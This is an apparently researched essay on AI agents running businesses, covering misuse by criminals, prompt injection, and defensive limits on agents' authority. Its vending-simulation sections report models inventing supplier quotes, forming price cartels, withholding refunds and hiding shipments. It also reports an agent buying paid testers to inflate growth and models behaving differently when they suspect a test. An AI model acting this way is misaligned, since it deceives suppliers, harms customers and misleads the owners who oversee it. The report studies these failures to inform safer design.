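The documented cases mostly involve crimes that existed long before language models, such as romance scams, extortion and smuggling. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were generally adding AI to their existing methods, and it cites a Cambodian scam network that used AI to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about hacking a year later. None of the operations in its report depended on a technique new to defenders, but the labour had become much cheaper.

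Cheaper labour can still lead to a lot more crime. Suppose one in 20 people who hear from the fake lamp shop pays $60, so the swindler takes in an average of $3 per person contacted. If he has to pay somebody $5 to deal with each person, he loses money. If an agent does the work for 50 cents, his profit is $2.50 per person, or $25,000 from 10,000 people. Small businesses also become more attractive targets, because a thief no longer needs a large haul to cover his costs.

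Lower costs also change who can commit a crime. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users were now set apart by how well they organised the AI's work rather than by technical skill. An agent that is good at running a business might eventually supply that management skill too.

So far, people have kept the most important decisions. In the hacking cases, they usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. More autonomous attacks weren't always more harmful, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. But almost all the cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved models less capable than the company's best, so criminals may be able to do more with the strongest agents than these cases show.

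Prompt injection is arguably the misuse closest to a new kind of crime, because its target has to be an AI agent. It resembles an old fraud in which a caller pretends to be the boss and tells a clerk to make an urgent payment. But clerks vary, and one who has been fooled may warn the others. Thousands of businesses could use the same agent, and a trick that fools it at one business could be used against the rest before anyone warns them.

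Automation could also make large frauds harder to investigate. The Cambodian network needed workers to talk to its victims, and workers can escape, complain about their pay or go to the police. A network that replaced them with agents would hold fewer people captive, which would be an improvement, but investigators would also have fewer witnesses.

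## Deception and price-fixing by agents told to make a profit

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. Suppose the owner of the lamp shop tells her agent only to make as much profit as it can. The agent pays its current supplier $30 a lamp, but it emails a second supplier to say it pays $24. The second supplier matches the false price, and the shop saves $6 on every lamp. The owner may never read the email. She intends only the profit, and the agent chooses to lie to get it, whereas in misuse a person intends the harm.

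The agent must also know that its statement is false, since an agent that misremembers a price has only made a mistake. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies, because a model doesn't always write down its reasons, but a looser rule would count many honest errors as lies.

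### Conduct in the vending simulations

Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2 and its competitive version, Arena, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Andon Labs scores agents only on their final bank balance and tells them so in the instructions, which are on its page for the benchmark. Lying to a supplier or ignoring a customer therefore lowers the score only if it costs the agent money.

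| Model | Towards rivals | Towards suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel | Invented quotes, withheld refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five Arena games | Invented a rival quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests |
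| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it | No lies to suppliers found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about 30 times | Invented price histories, refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | Did not collude | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to rivals but did not collude | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, told one supplier that it ordered everything from them, more than 500 units a month, and then claimed to have much lower quotes from other distributors. Andon Labs found that the model had made up the quotes, according to a newsletter from the business magazine Inc. The fan site Claude World reports that the model had in fact bought from competitors, and that the supplier cut its prices by 40 percent. The site also quotes the model's review of its year, which lists "Refund Avoidance" as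 a strategy that saved hundreds of dollars.

In Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to keep their prices up. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in simulated time, denied doing so.

Opus 4.8, which followed in May, behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no lies to suppliers and no false promises of refunds, both of which had appeared in earlier Claude models. It still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it considered whether other agents might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also threatened a price war against agents that sold below the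 agreed price.

Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but most of the failures that Andon Labs lists have nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left its machine mostly empty. It also paid about twice as much as Opus 4.7 after haggling, which may be partly because it didn't invent price quotes.

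In June, some of the earlier behavior reappeared in Claude Fable 5. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the result suggests but doesn't establish that Fable 5 is more prone to do so.

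Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even allowing for this, its emails were more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8's to be about coordinating prices.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. That would be worrying for an owner who relies on spot checks, but one refusal is weak evidence for it.

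### A price floor that lasted a day

The July games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 show why agents have an incentive both to form cartels and to break them. Drinks cost the agents $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus 5 matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

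Suppose customers want 90 bottles and always buy the cheapest. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents a bottle and earns $19.50. An agent that charges $2.14 sells all 90 at a profit of 64 cents a bottle and earns $57.60. If the others match it the next day, each earns $19.20, only 30 cents less than before. But each can now gain by charging $2.13, and if the undercutting continues, profits shrink towards zero. A cartel therefore needs a way to punish cheats, such as the price wars that Opus 4.8 threatened.

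TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. This is evidence that Opus 5 doesn't keep agreements, but it is a poor measure of harm to the public. Customers are better off when a cartel collapses, so a model that kept a single agreement might cost them more than one that broke 11.

Other conduct by Opus 5 was clearly harmful. It offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened them with a price war if they refused. It never lied directly to customers, according to Inc. Russia, but it deliberately ignored people who were entitled to refunds. Across all six Arena games, it paid customers a total of $8.54. It recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements.

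### The models of autumn 2026

Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda and its supplier refused to go down to $1.00, so it told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00. The competitor matched that price.

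GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent that has written down a dishonest policy may follow it for the rest of the year without reconsidering it.

Andon Labs had previously used OpenAI's models as its example of good scores without misconduct. GPT-5.6 Sol's broken price floor doesn't fit that description well, unless the description covers only dealings with suppliers. GPT-6 Astra is more reassuring because it never lied and still has the highest average balance in Vending-Bench 2, at about $15,500. Grok 4.7, which misbehaved in more ways than Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, averaged about $10,500.

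An agent can do well at this task without lying, but a lie can still raise its profit, as it did when suppliers matched invented quotes. Refusing refunds seems to matter less. Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars that way in a test where it averaged about $8,000. In Arena, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who received a faulty item and still beat Opus 4.7, which refunded none.

### A real app for 24 hours

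Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol control of a real business, a small iPhone app called GutCheck. The agent, named Saul, had an unlocked computer, an email address, $250 in a bank account and a $100 payment card. Its instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the agent's actions over the next 24 hours.

Saul first made legitimate improvements to the app, then looked for ways to advertise it. Bot detectors kept it off sites such as Reddit, and login errors stopped it from buying ads. It asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome if it could promote the app there. When a bot check blocked its post, he agreed to post for it. Saul's request was a nuisance for him, but it wasn't dishonest.

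As the deadline approached, Saul's methods got worse. It repeatedly emailed people who had signed up to test the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, first discounting it to $4.99 a year and finally making the app free. It also set up a $99.50 campaign with 50 paid testers to increase the number of users, and encouraged those testers to pay for the app, so any resulting sales would have come from people the business was paying.

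That last plan would have mainly harmed the owner, because anyone who judged the day's work by the number of users or sales would have seen growth that the agent had bought. The plan didn't work, since the app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

Bottleneck Labs says in its headline that the agent lost $447, but the balances it lists fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. That is exactly the price of the tester campaign, so it seems to be all the cash that Saul spent. The other $347.50 must come from costs outside those balances, most likely the charge for running the model, which processed 320.7 million input tokens. That would be about $1.08 per million, a believable price if the software reused much of the text from one turn to the next. If that explanation is right, the owner lost more money on computing than on the agent's bad decisions.

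This was a single run with an unusually urgent instruction, so we can't infer from it how often a business agent would behave this way. But the run involved real money and real people, and the agent wasn't instructed to do whatever it took.

### Owners who set only a goal

Owners may also find it easier to profit from dishonesty when they can leave the details to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine.

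The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine. In one condition, participants wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". In another, they chose example data for the machine to learn from. In a third, they set a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, and let the machine work out what to report.

About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75 percent when they wrote explicit rules. With the dial, more than 84 percent cheated to some degree. People who chose example data fell in between. Participants who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, while those who turned the dial towards profit could get the same money without doing so.

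The researchers also had people give written instructions to language models and to human agents. The human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions less than half the time, while the models did so in most cases. A bookkeeper's refusal is one check on a dishonest owner, and these models were much less likely to refuse. They are now more than a year out of date, so newer ones might refuse more often.

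The experiments make it harder to distinguish misuse from an agent's own wrongdoing. Someone who sets the dial to profit in a game about reporting die rolls knows roughly how the machine will increase it. The lamp shop's owner has less reason to suspect anything, because an agent can increase her profit in many honest ways. But if she reads about the invented quotes and leaves the instructions unchanged, she begins to resemble the people who turned the dial. The stakes in the game were also tiny, and people may be more careful when a lie could make them lose a business.

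### Pricing software before language models

People worried about cartels run by software long before AI agents could run businesses. In an early case in 2015, the US Department of Justice prosecuted an online poster seller who had agreed on prices with his rivals and written software to keep to them. The software only carried out an agreement that people had made.

Economists then asked whether programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs started with no information about the market and learned by trying different prices and tracking what each one earned. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

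The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their extra profits were typically 70 to 90 percent of what they would have gained by acting as a single monopoly. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, as the vending agents had threatened to do by email. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and conditions in a real market would have changed long before then.

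There is also some evidence from real prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins didn't change when only one station appeared to have adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent when both had. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so the estimate depends on those inferences being correct.

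Language models need far less practice than earlier pricing algorithms to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents kept prices above the competitive level even though they couldn't send each other messages and could only see past prices. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much they charged. Agents told that a lower price usually sells more products set lower prices than the others, but still above the competitive level.

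Unlike the earlier cases, the vending agents seek open agreement by emailing their rivals to propose minimum prices. An investigator could find those emails, but would find no such proposal between two programs that learn to match each other's prices. A shop owner could stop the emails by blocking her agent from contacting competitors. The evidence from Fish and colleagues suggests that this alone wouldn't guarantee competitive prices, particularly if all the lamp shops in a town used the same model.

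### How far the instructions explain it

A reader could reasonably object that the vending agents did what their instructions rewarded. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". The Arena instructions for another Claude model, Mythos Preview, went further and threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to notes on Anthropic's system card for that model. A human manager given such an order might well conclude that the owner didn't mind some lying.

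The instructions can't fully explain the misconduct, because models behaved very differently in the same simulation. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 never joined one. Astra made more money than either without lying. Whatever Anthropic changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 reduced collusion but didn't stop the invented quotes, which suggests that training against one kind of misconduct doesn't automatically remove others.

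Instructions to make money may encourage misconduct, and two older experiments suggest that instructions to obey the law partly reduce it. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 acted as a stock trader for a struggling firm and received an illegal insider tip. It often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Instructions against illegal conduct made this less common, but even an explicit ban on insider trading didn't eliminate it.

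Köbis and colleagues found much the same when they added warnings against cheating to the die game. Warnings that prohibited the specific form of dishonesty worked best, but even those usually left some cheating. A lamp shop's owner would therefore do better to write "never state a price that a supplier has not quoted" than "behave ethically", though she can write such rules only for misconduct she has thought of.

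Both experiments used models much weaker than current ones, so she can't infer from them how well the rule would work now. Andon Labs could test it directly by repeating the Arena games with one added sentence about competition law and another about refunds, leaving everything else the same. GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 to run for a simulated year, so a dozen runs of a single agent would cost less than $1,300.

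### Whether the agents thought it was a game

Many of the agents suspected they were in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. It might have paid if it had believed that a real person was waiting for the money. Just as people can bluff at poker without becoming liars at work, an agent that cheats a simulated supplier isn't necessarily more dangerous to a real one.

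But suspecting a test can also make agents behave better. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it thought the simulation might penalize it for colluding. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had turned it down because it valued integrity. A model that behaves well only because it expects a penalty could behave worse in a real shop where it doesn't expect anyone to check. So even when we know that an agent suspected a test, we can't tell whether it would behave better or worse in a real business.

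Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Petersson accepts that his agents knew about the simulation but doesn't think this excuses them. He argues that people can generally tell a game from real life, and that nobody has yet shown that current models can. This is a fair point about the burden of proof. Saul also bought fake users in a real business. The 2026 incidents in which AI laboratories' own agents exceeded their authorised scope happened in real businesses too, and led to a new test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

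### Why the shop agents were lenient

Agents running real shops have mostly been too generous rather than too ruthless. Claudius gave away discounts, and the newsroom version bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to Futurism. No public account of these trials describes a shop agent forming a cartel or systematically cheating its suppliers. One could conclude that agents become ruthless only in simulations.

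The choice of models is another possible explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last model to run Claudius, was also honest in the vending simulation, and GPT-5.5, the Stockholm café's second model, had refused to join Fable 5's cartels. The models with the worst records in simulation, such as Opus 5 and Grok 4.7, are not reported to have run any of the shops. Somebody would have to put one of these models in charge of a real shop to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setting.

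The agents running the shops also had fewer chances to do this sort of harm. A cartel needs competitors who will cooperate, and the human owners of the boutiques near Andon Market would probably ignore an email proposing one. In Project Vend's first phase, Andon Labs played the wholesaler. The customers were often Anthropic employees who could complain to the people running the experiment, whereas the simulated customers whom Opus 5 ignored had no one else to complain to.

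An agent can be lenient with one person and dishonest with another. Luna put up with a clerk's repeated lateness but also misled callers about its tea. An agent that gives in to whoever is asking could refund a persistent customer, then invent a quote to recover the money from a supplier.

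## Building narrower systems instead

Most of the harms in the shops and simulations came from agents that could do many jobs. One proposed remedy is to build systems that do less, but its supporters disagree about what to limit. Some want every system to have a stated task. Others would divide the work among many limited services, restrict certain combinations of abilities, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

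### Testing a system with no stated task

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in 2024 on the origins of the pursuit of AGI. In the abstract, they argue that standard engineering methods work for systems with specific applications, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper ends by urging researchers to build well-defined and well-scoped systems.

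A test compares what a product did with what it should have done. For example, an engineer can check that a lamp doesn't overheat at its rated voltage. But if a system accepts any request and can produce any output, nobody can list the correct results, and a thousand good answers are weak evidence that the next one will be good.

In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru says that older speech recognition programs, for example, misheard words but didn't make up whole passages. OpenAI's Whisper, a single large model that transcribes and translates speech, sometimes makes them up. In one transcript, it turned a remark about a necklace into an account of a man killing people with a knife. Doctors also use Whisper for patient notes.

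The example shows that a more general method can add a new kind of failure to an old task. It is weaker evidence that such systems are untestable, because anyone who has kept the recording can check the transcript against it. Gebru and Torres's argument is hard to answer when a company claims that its machine can safely do anything, but less convincing when a company uses a general model for one job and tests it on that job.

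### An operating domain for refunds

Engineers who work on self-driving cars already define a system's job with an operational design domain, which sets out the conditions and tasks for which they build, test and approve it. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may still be unsafe on city streets or in snow.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea to AI in general. She wrote that without such a domain, assessing the risks of a general model is "intractable" because it has too many possible uses. She noted that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that no equivalent exists for "generic" vehicles. Under her proposal, a company that uses one model in several fields would need a separate assessment for each. Her employer at the time, the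 security company Trail of Bits (2023), told a US government consultation that auditors should measure an AI system against verifiable claims about what it is supposed to do.

Khlaaf's categories include the application, the people involved, the ways harm could occur, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. A domain for an agent that handles refunds at the lamp shop might look like this.

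| Category | The agent handles | A person handles |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Refunds for late, missing, broken or wrong lamps | Injuries, fires, legal threats |
| People | Customers who pass an identity check | Suppliers, reporters, anyone asking about someone else's order |
| Routes | Email and web chat in English, photographs of the lamp | Phone calls, other attachments |
| Money | Up to $200, returned to the original payment method | Larger sums, any other account |
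| Data | This customer's order and payment | Other customers' records, the ledger |
| Fair treatment | The same refund for the same fault, whatever the customer's age, name or disability | Complaints of discrimination |
| Conditions | Normal trading | Product recalls, courier strikes |

The hotel's $1,400 refund falls outside this domain, so the owner would have to deal with it. For everything inside the domain, an assessor can go through the rows, list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by likelihood and severity. For example, paying a refund twice is fairly likely but costs little, while giving a customer's address to a violent former partner is unlikely but could be disastrous.

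The narrow domain also makes testing manageable. If it covers four kinds of complaint, three delivery states, two payment methods and two identity-check results, there are 48 combinations. A tester who simulates each one 100 times has 4,800 conversations. If none of them leads to a wrong payment, she can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of wrong payments is below about 1 in 1,600, provided that real conversations resemble her tests. She couldn't do this calculation for an everything machine because she couldn't list the combinations.

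However, real conversations may not resemble the tests. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) notes that an operating domain depends on people's understanding of the variations a system will meet. A car can detect rain, but a refund agent has no sensor that tells it when a customer is lying. Because customers can write anything in a message, the shop can limit what the agent does more firmly than what it reads.

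Khlaaf also argues that a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still be unsafe. If the owner wants fewer refunds, an agent that ignores valid complaints meets its requirements but harms customers. A domain that the owner alone defines and checks won't prevent this.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, argued in the New York Times in 2025 that specialised systems misbehave less because they do a narrower range of things. The AutoVend simulation gives his argument some support. Its fixed-rule program finished with almost the same assets every time and could not propose a cartel. But the drug-discovery program that designed toxic molecules was also narrow. Narrowing a system leaves it fewer ways to misbehave, but one of those may still be very harmful.

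### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler accepts that people will want AI that can do everything, but doubts that it has to be a single agent. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translation. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover every task. If the lamp shop began selling abroad, for example, its owner could ask for a tool that fills in customs forms, and a development service would build and test one.

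Drexler separates the breadth of a system's task from the breadth of its knowledge. A translation service may need to know about medicine, law and cooking to translate well, but it still only translates. Similarly, an agent that only handles refunds needs to know more than the refund policy. If a customer writes that her lamp smells of burning, the agent should recognise a fire risk and call a person, but with only the policy to go on, it might offer her another lamp of the same kind.

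Separate services can also compete with and check one another, and their builders can restrict the information and resources that pass between them. But Drexler acknowledges that such services could help criminals or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He also says that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging in the collection need more study. This is a serious gap for a business, because an owner who adds software that starts each service when the previous one finishes, with no person in between, has something close to an everything machine again.

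In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental work). A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. DeepMind's AlphaGo is far better than people at the board game Go but can't do anything else. A system that only answers questions can be general and very capable without acting by itself. Aguirre would put the heaviest legal liability on developers of systems that have all three properties, and less on those who can show that one is missing or safely under control.

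The shop agents tested so far are general and fairly autonomous but often not very competent. Aguirre would treat a trustworthy but limited personal assistant leniently, and Claudius might have qualified as limited, though not as trustworthy. His criterion was designed to address the danger of people losing control of their civilisation to machines, not problems like a vending agent ignoring refund requests. Like OpenAI's definition of AGI, it also leaves out authority.

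Aguirre concedes in a note that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. The makers of shop agents did roughly this by putting a chatbot's model in a loop with some tools. A developer can sell a model that only answers questions, but it can't easily stop a buyer from turning that model into an agent in the same way.

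### Small models for routine work

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia argue that most of an agent's work is repetitive and doesn't need a large general model. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough to be practical on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 generally meant one with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion.

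They suggest that a company start with a large model and record the requests its agent sends to the model. After removing private information, the company groups similar requests and trains a small model for each group, usually with 10,000 to 100,000 examples. In the lamp shop, one of these models might extract delivery dates from couriers' emails.

Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could reliably handle between 40 and 70 percent of the requests in three open-source agents. They judged this from the kinds of work involved and didn't test it by replacing the models. If a shop's requests all cost the same and it moved 60 percent of them to a model that cost a twentieth as much, its bill would fall by 57 percent. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the remaining, more difficult requests would tend to be longer.

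Making an agent cheaper doesn't necessarily make it narrower. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models by default, but keeps large ones for the hardest cases, including judgements that affect safety. A large general model would therefore still deal with the angry hotel and the strange invoice, where a mistake is most likely to be expensive. Training a small model for one job also doesn't necessarily stop it from doing others.

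A fixed output format narrows the system further. Belcak and colleagues recommend training each model to use a single format, because the surrounding software may fail if the format changes. A fixed format can also limit the harm an attacker can do. Suppose the software accepts only a date from the model that reads couriers' emails. An attacker who hides instructions in an email can then make the shop expect lamps on the wrong day, but can't use that model to send a refund.

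### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can also limit what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from a body of text and trained models from scratch on the rest. Their software first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which amounted to less than 10 percent of all documents. In the full version of the method, a small language model then classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data.

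The models had 6.9 billion parameters. On one test of potentially dangerous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge did not measurably decline. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted this after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred.

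The researchers admit that ten thousand steps is not a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting suitable text, since the fairly harmless research material they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce.

Developers can instead remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. This is cheaper because it starts from a finished model, but it often hides the knowledge instead of erasing it. Reviewing earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues describe unlearning methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and hard to evaluate. They also tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that trained such a model on its own emails could therefore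 undo the protection by accident.

Filtering has a different weakness, which is that the filtered models could still answer questions about the missing biology when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An agent with a web browser might find such a passage itself. Adding circuit breaking made it much harder to get answers from the filtered models this way, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model, so the model's extra help may be small.

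For a shop agent, the bigger problem is deciding what to filter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. An agent's willingness to lie to suppliers is probably such a tendency. Claude Opus 5.5 needed only the prices it had paid and some multiplication to invent its old distributor's prices, and an agent that keeps a shop's books has to be able to multiply.

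Swindlers and honest shops both need skills such as persuading hesitant buyers. Filtering those skills out would make a model safer but of little use for running a shop.

An agent that runs a shop honestly also needs knowledge of how fraud works to recognise it. Claude Opus 4.8, which may have had less business training than its predecessor, was more honest with suppliers but lost far more money to fraudulent wholesalers. Other things changed between the two models, so this is only a hint that removing business skills may make a model both more honest and more gullible.

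### The lamp shop with three agents

Suppose the lamp shop's owner replaces her agent with three. One counts and orders stock, one answers customers, and one pays bills and keeps the accounts. If the three can't communicate, some harms disappear. For example, a customer can't talk the customer agent into an undeserved refund, because that agent has no way to pay one. But the shop can't run this way, because the customer agent can't promise a delivery date without knowing the stock, and the hotel never gets its $1,400 back. The owner therefore has to connect the agents, which brings back some of the harms.

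| Harm | Agents separate | Agents connected | What a check could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer talks the shop into a refund | Gone | Returns if the accounts agent pays on request | Compare the request with the order, payment and deliveries |
| Fake invoice redirects a payment | Gone if only the stock agent reads invoices | Returns if the stock agent can pass on bank details | Reject any message that contains bank details |
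| Agent records a delivery twice | Confined to the stock record | Spreads to promises and accounts | Compare deliveries with the supplier's statement |
| Agent invents a quote | Remains | Remains | Nothing, because the lie goes straight to the supplier |
| Owner orders a fraud | Remains, but takes more work | Remains | Little, because the owner can switch it off |

The owner can also put checks on the connections between agents. When a single agent decides on a refund and pays it, the decision may be hard to find in the long record of its work. With three agents, the customer agent has to send the accounts agent a request. If that request can contain only an order number, a quantity and an amount, an ordinary program can check it. For the hotel, the program would confirm that 28 of the 40 lamps never shipped, multiply 28 by $50 and approve $1,400. It would reject a request for $14,000. The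 customer agent also couldn't ask for the money to go to a new account, because the request has no field for one.

Much of this protection disappears if the agents send each other ordinary prose, because the customer agent could then pass on a customer's false claim that head office had approved an extra refund. The agent that receives this message may not question it. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency.

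More agents also need more connections. If each of three agents can write to the other two, there are six one-way connections to design and test. If the owner used a separate agent for each of the eight steps in the hotel's order, there could be 56. Each agent would be easier to test, but the shop as a whole might be harder to test. She would probably do better to divide the work only where a check is most useful, such as between promising a refund and paying it. She could also put the same check in front of a single agent's payment tool, which would restrict the agent's access without making the agent narrower.

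### Why owners may still prefer a general agent

General models often do narrow jobs better than specialised ones. Belcak and colleagues consider the objection that a large model will beat a small one of the same generation even at a simple task, because it understands language better. They reply that a company can train the small model for the task, give it more time to reason and break the work into easy parts. This is convincing for reading courier emails, but less so when the hard part is noticing that a case is unusual, as in the bank test where a customer asked to freeze a card that the agent should have cancelled.

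In the AutoVend results, only the best of the five general models beat the conventional program. A shop owner who can afford that model may lose money by insisting on a narrow tool, but the program may be a better choice than a weaker model.

Competition could also push companies towards agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outcompete tools, partly because a tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice. The founders of Andon Labs expect much the same. Drexler, however, sees little competitive reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

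Both views could be right, because a quick reply to a customer may win a sale, while a shop gains almost nothing by signing a lease overnight. Competition may therefore push owners to hand routine decisions to agents while people keep the largest ones. But the invented quotes and ignored refunds in the vending simulations all happened in routine work, so an owner who made only the largest decisions would not have prevented them.

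## Limits on an agent's permissions, money and data

An owner who prefers a general agent can still give it very little authority. Her agent may know how to negotiate a lease, but it can't commit her to one if the landlord accepts only her signature. Most of the limits she could use come from ordinary security and accounting practices that companies already apply to their staff.

These limits work best when something other than the model enforces them. The lamp shop's owner could tell her agent never to spend more than $2,000 a day, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says its vending agents commonly gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. If her bank refuses payments above the daily limit, the limit holds even when the agent forgets it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, recommends placing each control as close as possible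 to the harm it limits, so the payment system should enforce the spending limit.

### The ordinary limits

Least privilege is the security rule that each component gets only the access it needs for its task. An agent replying to the hotel needs to see the hotel's order, but not other customers' addresses. The table shows how this rule and six other limits might work in the lamp shop.

| Limit | In the lamp shop | Harm it bounds |
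|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The customer agent can open one order at a time and has no bank login | Leaks and payments by an agent whose job requires neither |
| Separation of duties | One party requests a refund, another approves it, a third records it | A mistake or fraud that only one party would see |
| Spending cap | The bank stops payments after $2,000 a day | The total paid out before somebody notices |
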